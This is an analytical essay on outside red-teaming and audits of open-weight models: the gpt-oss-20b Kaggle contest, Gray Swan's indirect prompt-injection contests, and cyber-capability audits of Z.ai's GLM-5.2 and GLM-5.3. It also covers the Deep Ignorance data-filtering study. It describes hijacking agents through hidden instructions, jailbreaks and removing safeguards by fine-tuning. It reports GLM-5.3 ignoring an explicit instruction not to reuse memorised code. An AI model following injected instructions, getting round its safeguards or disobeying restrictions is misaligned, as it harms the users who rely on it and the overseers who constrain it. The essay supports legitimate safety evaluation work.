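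Many AI researchers did not know that these channels existed. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may share a flaw, so researchers who did know of the channels often had to fill in several forms about the same flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, notes that many AI flaws fall outside the threats that software companies traditionally plan for, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair.

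In response, Longpre and colleagues built a shared form, also called FLARE-AI. It has six required fields and can send one report to many developers, security agencies and databases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face helped design it. Nobody has yet measured whether it produces more reports or quicker repairs. Longpre and colleagues also leave for future work the flaws that fine-tuned versions inherit from the original model. A report about gpt-oss-20b could therefore reach OpenAI without reaching the people who maintain modified copies.

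### OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b challenge

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025, and opened its contest the same day on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The model can run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, so almost anyone could take part. *Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) gave teams three weeks to submit up to five previously unreported flaws, with a write-up and files that let others reproduce them. Suggested topics included deception, cheating on a task's scoring, using tools destructively, leaking private data, and behaving better in tests than in normal use. Testers could study the weights but could not retrain or alter them.

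The judges scored each flaw from 0 to 10 on severity, the number of people it could harm, novelty, reproducibility and the quality of the method used to find it. A direct duplicate of a known flaw scored zero for novelty, and edit times were used to help decide who had found a flaw first. Three of the seven judges worked for OpenAI, and the others included researchers from Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Ten teams would win $50,000 each.

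MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries. If every team had submitted as many flaws as the rules allowed, the judges would have had 16 days to assess at least 3,000 flaws. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an account of how the judges assessed the entries.

One of the ten prizes went to the company Holistic AI (2025) and University College London, for flaws that appeared only when the model worked as an agent, with tools, memory and the ability to delegate tasks. The company reports that one attack succeeded 67% of the time in an agent and never on the model alone. A team led by Shuo Chen of MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, reached the top 20 by finding weaknesses in safeguards that depend on the model's reasoning. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (2025),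 one of the works that cite the contest, examines the kind of failure that the OLMo judges had struggled to assess.

About fifteen teams presented their findings at a workshop in October. Durner, one of the presenters, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* having studied whether the model leaked information supplied to it and whether it hid its abilities during tests. Durner's favourite entry was by Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui, who investigated how the model distinguishes its own reasoning from text written by others.

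### More testers and more duplicates

OpenAI's Kaggle contest had about twelve times as many participants and three times as many entries as the one at DEF CON. The entries are hard to compare, since an OLMo report might be one prompt and a Kaggle entry could contain five documented flaws. Neither contest's organisers appear to have published a count of distinct flaws, so we can't work out how that count grew with the number of participants, as Maillart and colleagues did for software bounties.

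The organisers' and entrants' published accounts suggest plenty of overlap. The vast majority of OLMo reports concerned a single use on the model card, content filtering. In the Kaggle contest, Chen's team and the team of Ye and Cui both worked on the model's reliance on reasoning to decide what it may do. Other people were discussing similar attacks online while the contest was open. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025) rebuilt three of these public attacks to compare them with its own findings. Such publicity helps a careful team avoid repeating old work, though it may also draw more people to the same weakness.

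A later contest provides better numbers. In late 2025, Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, invited people to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the emails, web pages and files they read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, some of them open-weight, and succeeded 8,648 times. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts and showed no sign of levelling off.

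That seems to favour large crowds, but the count depends on how duplicates are defined. Dziemian and colleagues removed an attack only if its text exactly matched that of another attack on the same model and task, so two wordings of one trick counted as two successes. They also found general strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 test scenarios and on models from several developers. The number of separate weaknesses was therefore probably far below 8,648. A few skilled participants had an outsized effect on the results, as Weber would have expected.

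Duplicates also take up judges' time. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of software bug bounties, notes that platforms still receive many reports of the same underlying problem, which slows their responses. OpenAI gave known flaws a zero for novelty, which removed most of the reason to submit them, but someone still had to recognise them as known.

More testers may not widen the search if they all work from the same instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five open-weight models. They kept the AI attacker the same and changed only its instructions. Instructions that named either a broad area of harm or one very specific harm led to more successful attacks than those in between. Including examples of harm was associated with more successful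 attacks, while including definitions of harm was associated with fewer. They conclude that whoever writes the instructions largely decides which risks an exercise can reveal.

AI attackers probably follow instructions more closely than people do. The OLMo organisers gave their hackers little direction, hoping for surprises, but most of the hackers tried to get past the safeguards. Recruiting lawyers, doctors or speakers of less common languages would probably have broadened the search more than recruiting 500 more hackers.

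### Whether the testers needed the weights

The OLMo contest made little use of the fact that anyone can download the model. Most of the accepted reports came from people who typed prompts into a web page run by Dreadnode, a security start-up. The page recorded every prompt and answer, so testers couldn't submit only the failures and hide the successes, as they could have with private copies. But McGregor and colleagues thought better tools would have helped, including methods that use the weights to calculate an attack.

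The weights were more useful on Kaggle. Ye and Cui examined the model's internal activity to explain why their attack worked, which they could not have done through a chat window. The attack was only text, though, and Durner reports that it also worked on o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models. The *Quant Fever* team ran the model on its own machines. Running a model locally gives testers full control over the raw text that enters it. Some of the public attacks required this control, which hosted chat apps normally prevent. Holistic AI's findings depended on the agent built around the model, and an ordinary programming interface would probably have been enough to produce them.

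Because the contest banned retraining, entrants could not fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, the attack that most clearly separates open-weight models from hosted ones. The contest therefore mostly covered flaws that hosted models also have. Gray Swan's contests show how many successful attacks people can make through an interface alone. In Gray Swan (2025), the company counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models in one month that spring.

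### What happened after the reports

Both contests worked well for finding flaws and reporting them to the developer. Judges from the Allen Institute and OpenAI had promised to read the submissions, so testers did not have to search for the right form or wonder whether anyone would reply.

The repairs were much more limited. During the OLMo contest the judges changed the model card, and McGregor and colleagues wrote that this made it much less likely that "responsible users" would repeat the legal mistakes. The new card could only help people who read it, and it did not change the copies of OLMo already in use. The contest also found jailbreaks that the institute had not previously accounted for, and McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit.

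There appears to be no public record that OpenAI changed gpt-oss-20b's released weights because of the Kaggle contest or used the findings in a later model, though it may have used them privately in its hosted models. In April 2026, OpenAI's Hugging Face page still listed gpt-oss-20b, with no mention of a revised version. Three weeks after the workshop, the company released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from the original gpt-oss models to classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI also tested how safely the new models behave as chatbots, in case people used them that way, but it doesn't seem to have linked the models to the contest. ROOST later ran a hackathon on them and reported that some of the 75 participants tried jailbreaks.

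Evidence that findings carry over to other models is easier to find. Ye and Cui continued their work with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and their paper *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) showed that leading models from 2026 or shortly before often mistake who wrote a piece of text. This finding could help several developers, whatever happens to gpt-oss-20b. But tests on weaker models may reveal little about stronger ones. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an account of the late-2025 Gray Swan contest by the US government agency CAISI, notes that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but not the other way round.

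Developers now seem to expect this kind of benefit. Gray Swan has repeated its contest on hidden instructions several times in 2026, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) announces that the company Reflection has entered its open-weight model Beam in a new three-week bounty. Reflection says it aims to improve "future models and safeguards", but it does not promise to repair the copies of Beam that people already have.

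Attackers can also read what contestants publish. A published jailbreak adds little for someone who wants forbidden instructions, because fine-tuning the model to remove its safeguards is already cheap. The risk is greater for a company that uses the model as an agent, because an outsider could use a published attack against it. But that company can also benefit most from the warning, by changing its software to limit what the agent can do.

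Gray Swan shared attacks on open-weight models more widely than attacks on closed ones. It gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. It publicly released 95 attacks on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, chosen because they did not work on any closed model.

### The complaint about outsourcing

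OpenAI's contest opened on the day the weights came out, so none of its findings could affect the decision to release them. For this reason, critics say such contests hand safety work to outsiders when it is too late to act on the findings. Weedon (2025) made a milder version of this criticism two days after the contest opened, in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*. Weedon, a former head of red-teaming at the games company Niantic, praised OpenAI for inviting outsiders but pointed out that it had given up the power to enforce safeguards or revoke access. OpenAI was also asking for new flaws without making clear which ones it already knew about or what it had done about them. Weedon thought the public could not tell real safety work from "accountability theater" unless companies explained how such findings changed their decisions.

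OpenAI justified the contest by arguing that finding subtle flaws takes "thousands of independent minds", and that each new flaw can become a reusable test. Before the release, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2025), OpenAI's researchers had fine-tuned the gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate the worst that an adversary could do with them. The fine-tuned models still performed worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI also argued that the marginal risk of the release was small, because on most of the biology tests at least one existing open model came close to matching the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b.

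METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. METR (2025) judged that the company had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones.

This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI left the gravest questions to the public. But more than a year later, OpenAI still doesn't seem to have answered Weedon's question about what became of the findings. The tests before release also concentrated on biology and hacking, while the contest was largely about deception, cheating and the misuse of tools. OpenAI could have run a three-week contest on those subjects through an interface before it published the weights, then retrained the model if the findings were serious enough. Research that needed the weights, such as Ye and Cui's explanation of why their attack succeeded, could still have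 been done after the release.

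## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: many audits of one model family

The developers of OLMo and gpt-oss held contests that invited outsiders to look for flaws. An open-weight model can also attract auditors without an invitation, as Z.ai's GLM models did in 2026. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on June 16. By June 25, two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had evaluated its hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Over the next four months or so, government institutes in the US, the UK and Japan tested GLM-5.2 or its successor, GLM-5.3. So did the nonprofit SaferAI, the security firm Irregular and Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

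At least eight outside testers examined the GLM model family in under five months. If more auditors make open-weight models safer, a corrected GLM-5.2, or at least GLM-5.3, should have shown some improvement.

### Three audits of GLM-5.2

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did the broadest audit, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which it completed on July 8 and published on July 17. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, so Z.ai could not watch the tests or cut off access.

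One of CAISI's two main measures of hacking skill was ExploitBench, a public test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score depends on how many of 16 capabilities the exploit achieves, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

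CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking overall as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5, and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected organisations. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, compared with 48.4% for Opus 4.8 and 70.5% for GPT-5.5.

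In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, and well-known jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of the ten ExploitBench tasks in these tests, which were worded so that nothing sounded malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison.

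GLM-5.2 did better when CAISI tested it as an agent. CAISI planted hostile instructions in simulated emails, documents and calendar entries, using 31 publicly available attacks, and none took control of the model. An automated search for new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones.

The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute published its own analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a decade of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

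AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on "The Last Ones", a much longer test that simulates a company network of about 20 machines with no active defenders. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 on average matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, about as far as Opus 4.5 got. AISI could not tell whether it stalled because it lacked a particular skill or because it couldn't sustain such a long plan.

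In August SaferAI reported on hacking and biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and refused none of the tasks it was set. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish testing it on hacking.

SaferAI found no refusals, while CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests, probably because the tasks were worded differently. CAISI's 30 requests were openly malicious, whereas SaferAI's biology tasks, at least, were "dual-use", meaning that an honest researcher might ask for the same help. CAISI also found no refusals on dual-use hacking tasks. If GLM-5.2 refuses only when users reveal malicious intent, its refusals offer little protection.

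SaferAI therefore mostly repeated CAISI's earlier point about hacking and extended it to biology. AISI's work overlapped less. It reached nearly the same estimate of GLM-5.2's skills using different tasks, which is better evidence than a second run of the same test, and it added the long simulated attack. It also found that a full run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6 at the developers' advertised rates.

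### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company made it by further training the same base model it had used for GLM-5.2. Z.ai's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, describes the hacking skill as "emergent" and says it "developed faster than we expected".

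The result was only partly surprising because, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai wanted the model to be better at finding flaws, but it also became much better at exploiting them.

Z.ai held back only the weights of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that customers could already pay to use the model through Z.ai's subscriptions and programming interface. A tiered access scheme also let selected security partners test it in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had added software to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai designed these safeguards to allow legitimate work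 such as fixing bugs and authorised security testing. Only the training stays with the model when someone downloads it, and Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people would modify or use a public model.

*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. The researcher took this as a sign that Chinese developers were managing the risks of open weights in a more sophisticated way. But two weeks is a short time for an audit. After GLM-5.2 was released, CAISI took 22 days to complete its assessment and another nine to publish it.

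Z.ai presented the release as a way to help defenders, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers need strong tools too, and that a few makers of closed models should not control those tools. It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, much as Anthropic's OSS Scanner later did for curl. It also published a list of software flaws that its models had found. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) puts the total at 2,436 verified flaws in 269 projects, found with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab.

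Reports differ on how serious the flaws were. Axios wrote that more than 1,000 were critical or high in severity, while *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* calls the same group "medium-to-high risk". It also matters what counted as "verified". noze's *GLM-5.3*, published four days after the launch, notes that the researchers who built CyberGym, a vulnerability-finding test, had to sort through 759 crashes by hand to confirm nine previously unknown flaws.

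Z.ai's ledger lists flaws in other people's software, such as the Linux kernel. Repairing them makes that software safer, including against attackers who use GLM-5.3, but doesn't fix the flaws in GLM-5.3's own safeguards. The outside auditors examined those flaws once the weights were public.

### CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular test GLM-5.3

In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

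Anthropic followed on September 29 with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but accepted that defenders could benefit too.

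Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because customers can run GLM-5.3 themselves as a cheaper alternative to its closed models. Anthropic had also justified its restrictions on Mythos Preview by predicting that such skills would spread, so finding that GLM-5.3 is dangerous supported that decision.

CAISI's figures still support Anthropic's findings about the model's abilities. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 out of 16 on ExploitBench, or 61%, slightly above the 57.2% it had recorded for Mythos Preview in July. The two models were close, and Mythos Preview could actually be ahead, because CAISI counted the best of three attempts for GLM-5.3 and may not have done the same for Mythos Preview. A four-month lag also fits, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

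Other groups' findings give less support to the safeguard figures. SaferAI's trouble with Opus 4.7 suggests that Claude's safeguards are stricter, and Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack tasks, but the range of 64% to 100% is Anthropic's own. The range also matters less than it appears to because, as CAISI had noted in its GLM-5.2 report, people can remove a downloaded model's refusals, so such tests show only the minimum ease of misuse. Better refusals in GLM-5.3 would mainly have hindered people without the skill or patience to remove them.

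Irregular's audit, published at the end of October, placed GLM-5.3 in 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from mistakes, which ExploitBench does not test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a similar but not identical set of tests.

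Irregular's most original finding was that GLM-5.3 disobeyed an explicit instruction. The firm had inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had made some use of code it remembered from training. This broke no rule, but it meant that the test partly measured memory. When Irregular then told the model not to reproduce remembered code, the model repeatedly did so anyway and still arrived at the right answers.

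This matters to companies that let GLM-5.3 work unsupervised on their systems, and an auditor who checked only whether its answers were correct would have missed it. Irregular advised these companies to test how reliably the model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom.

### A faulty test and its correction

Japan's AI Safety Institute provides the best argument for having several auditors test the same model. Its evaluation of GLM-5.2, published on October 2, concluded that advanced hacking skills had so far spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. The institute then ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2, but these scores conflict with the article's headline, which says the new model's attack-code capability is more than double its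 predecessor's.

The institute checked its records and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted an exploit for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. It changed three settings in the software that connected the model to the test. Two controlled whether the software sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the third explicitly told the model to use its reasoning mode. The institute then ran both GLM models again with the same weights. GLM-5.3 scored 8.34, almost 14 times its first result, while GLM-5.2's score rose slightly to 3.37.

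Other people's results probably helped the institute recognise the mistake. Z.ai had already published a score for GLM-5.3 that was more than double GLM-5.2's, and others had reported on the model's skill at building exploits. Without those results, a single auditor might have told its government that GLM-5.3 was nearly harmless. The table compares ExploitBench scores from three organisations, as percentages of the maximum.

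| Tested by | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CAISI | 21.4% | about 61% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, after the correction | 21.0% | 52.1% |

The scores agree well, considering that the Japanese institute gave each model one attempt per task, while Z.ai combined its model's results from three. The agreement shows that Z.ai did not exaggerate its model's abilities much, if at all, which outsiders could not have known without testing the model themselves.

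None of these tests proves that GLM-5.3 could break into a real computer through its browser. The institute ran V8 on its own, without Chrome's other defences. The flaws were also public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included them, and Irregular's findings make that a practical concern. Still, the submitted exploits did run, and GLM-5.3 executed code of its choice on seven of the 41 tasks, at an average cost of about $17 per task.

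Those seven successes weaken an argument that was reasonable in August. In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, and it never got that far on any of the 41 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited this as a sign that the alarm about open-weight hacking "may exceed the threat".

### How far behind the closed models

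Several auditors estimated how far open models trail closed ones in cyber skills. The usual method is to find an older closed model that does about as well as the open one and count the months between their releases. This gap gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers can download something similar.

| Estimate by | Open-weight model | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Leading models, January to September 2025 | Internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
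| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several benchmarks together | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, in September | GLM-5.3 | Overall assessment | About 4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The gap for GLM-5.2 was larger on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI treated the long-attack figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks, but Irregular's results with GLM-5.3 fit the same pattern. Real break-ins are usually more like the long attacks, so four months probably underestimates how long an attacker would have to wait to download a complete substitute for the best closed model.

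In July, AISI was also careful not to predict that open-weight models would quickly match the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 matched or nearly matched it at building exploits.

The gap in skill may be the wrong measure of how useful each model is to an attacker, though. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models whose developers had switched off the outer filters, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public gets the filtered versions. If refusals keep Opus 4.7 from finishing SaferAI's hacking test, a criminal may already get more help from a slightly weaker open-weight model that never refuses.

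### What the audits changed

The auditors were good at finding problems in the GLM models, but it is less clear whether their findings reached anyone at Z.ai who would act on them. Z.ai could read their published reports, but it did not answer TechCrunch's questions about SaferAI's audit and did not immediately respond to Reuters about Irregular's. It doesn't appear to have released corrected weights for either model in response to an audit.

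Even if it had, many people would have gone on using the old weights. Hugging Face recorded about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a single month, and users had posted 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones there. Someone would have had to rebuild each of these from the corrected weights. People had also downloaded a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, more than 441,000 times by September 2, nearly five times as often as the full model, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a later post on the two models' licences. The published audits seem to have concentrated on the full model, so most early downloaders had little outside testing to rely on.

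The audits of GLM-5.2 may still have influenced GLM-5.3. CAISI's report, published four weeks before Z.ai announced the new model, noted that the company had published no results of its own on cyber skills, agent security or safeguards. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai published cyber scores, described new safeguards and delayed releasing the weights. These changes look like a response to the report, but Z.ai attributed the delay to the skills it had measured in GLM-5.3. It also had other reasons to be careful, such as Anthropic's example in restricting Mythos and the American debate about regulating Chinese open-weight models. SaferAI's audit came too late to have had much effect.

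The new safeguards, whether or not the audits prompted them, didn't fix the problem. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 helped build exploits whenever the request sounded innocent. Three months later, Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a set of tasks that were plainly attacks, and it refused none of them. GLM-5.3 also scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 at building exploits. These tests suggest that GLM-5.3 was more dangerous than GLM-5.2, despite the auditing in between.

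People outside Z.ai got much more out of the audits. A company choosing an agent to read its email could learn from CAISI that GLM-5.2 resists hijacking better than other open-weight models, and a company thinking of switching to GLM-5.3 could learn from Irregular that the model may ignore instructions. AISI's estimate gave defenders a rough deadline. The Japanese institute suggested that security teams consider which flaws an AI model has exploited when deciding what to patch first, but it had not tested whether this would improve their choices.

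People get these benefits by changing their own plans, which doesn't require Z.ai's cooperation. The benefits also don't grow in proportion to the number of auditors. A security team would learn almost nothing new from one more ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3, though it learned a lot from the first test of whether the model obeys restrictions.

Attackers can also read the audits and learn which free model is best at hacking. The audits probably helped them little, since Z.ai had already advertised GLM-5.3's scores two weeks before it released the weights. Defenders were also using the family by then. Hugging Face, for example, had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in.

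Governments now know a good deal about these models but have done little with that knowledge. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of advanced models did not appear to cover open-weight ones. The timing of audits also limits what they can achieve. CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular all published their findings on GLM-5.3 after Z.ai had released the weights and could no longer take them back. Earlier audits are possible. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, about a week before the planned release of that model's weights, when the developer could still have delayed it.

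## Safety research built on released weights

The people who audited Z.ai's GLM models needed Z.ai to act on their findings, but it doesn't appear to have corrected either model. Safety research depends less on the original developer, because researchers can publish what they learn from one open-weight model and anyone who trains another can use it. This is the best case for extending Weber's argument to AI, since each group of researchers can start from what the last one published.

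### What researchers can do with weights

Users of a hosted model normally see only its text inputs and outputs. Researchers who have the weights can also record activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), for example, examines activations in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B for signs of knowledge that further training has suppressed. Answers alone may not show whether a model retains such knowledge, because a model that has learned to withhold a fact can give the same answers as one that never learned it.

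Interpreting a model's activations takes a lot of preparation, which researchers can share. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many simpler features, some of which match recognisable ideas. In 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Researchers who study Gemma 2 can use these instead of training their own, and anyone can browse the features on the website Neuronpedia. But the autoencoders fit only the models they were built for, so researchers have a reason to keep studying Gemma 2 after most users have stopped using it.

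With the weights, researchers can also retrain a model to see what changes, or check a published result on the same model. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026) is an audit of 263 checkpoints, or saved copies of networks, that other groups had released from research on unlearning, which means altering a finished model so that it loses particular knowledge. The audit found that published scores varied between checkpoints and that surviving knowledge did not explain the variation. The released weights were not enough to test the cause, so the auditors also trained new networks and ran each unlearning method twice, once with the original software's defaults and once with a single operation switched off.

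Most open-weight releases allow only this partial checking. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.ai, 2026) acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce a whole training run without the data and code. The most useful research project on open-weight safety published nearly everything.

### Deep Ignorance

Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned whatever was in its training text. Fine-tuning can remove them within a few hundred steps, each a single adjustment of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to prevent the model from learning dangerous biology in the first place.

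To filter the training text, the researchers used WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Its questions are fairly harmless stand-ins for information that would help an attacker. The test comes with 24,453 scientific documents, from which an open-weight Llama model extracted key terms. A simple program then searched the training text for those terms, and more than 90% of the training documents contained too few to need further checking. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, selected which of the remaining documents to remove. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

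O'Brien and colleagues also made a cruder "strong" filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, about 8% of the main training text. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models had the same design and training settings, and one learned from unfiltered text for comparison.

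Someone who always chose the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original biology test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version that didn't show the options together. The table gives scores from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for the comparison model. Guessing would score about 25% on each test. MMLU is a general test of 57 subjects.

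| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter, then a weaker one for the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Unfiltered, with safeguards added after training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% |

The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. It did better on multiple choice, where filtering removed only 40 to 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The strongly filtered model lost 1.7 points on MMLU, but that test includes some biology, and the model with the weaker final filter lost almost nothing.

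The last row seems to favour safeguards added after training. The model in that row was trained with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material, and with another kind of training against attacks. It scored lower than the filtered models on one measure of dangerous biology knowledge and about as low on the other.

The ranking reversed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP documents for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens, or one for every 1,800 in the original training. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as the models with safeguards added after training. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' biology scores. Many people who modify an open-weight model mean no harm, and they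 could remove a safeguard like circuit breaking without noticing.

Filtering also doesn't depend on users installing an update, which is why repairs failed in the earlier cases. Everyone who downloads the model gets a version that never learned the material. But filtering helps only with models that developers have yet to train.

### The limits of filtering

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Their longest attack took 17 hours on two chips, and someone who can run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They thought good data might be harder to obtain. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and text that would help someone build a weapon should be harder to assemble than WMDP's proxy material. They had not tested how much this would slow an attacker.

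A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 new biology questions with help from the hosted model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the filtered models did well when given a paper's summary containing the answer to each question. A search tool might let a model make up for much of what it never learned, although the researchers point out that a person with the same tool could read the page themselves. Circuit breaking helped here, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection. None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

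O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude rewrite the biology documents with false information, then added the false versions to the training text, hoping to make the model even less useful to an attacker. The false documents didn't clearly help, and they often raised biology scores. Publishing this result could save other groups from repeating the experiment. A company that had tried it privately would have had little reason to tell anyone.

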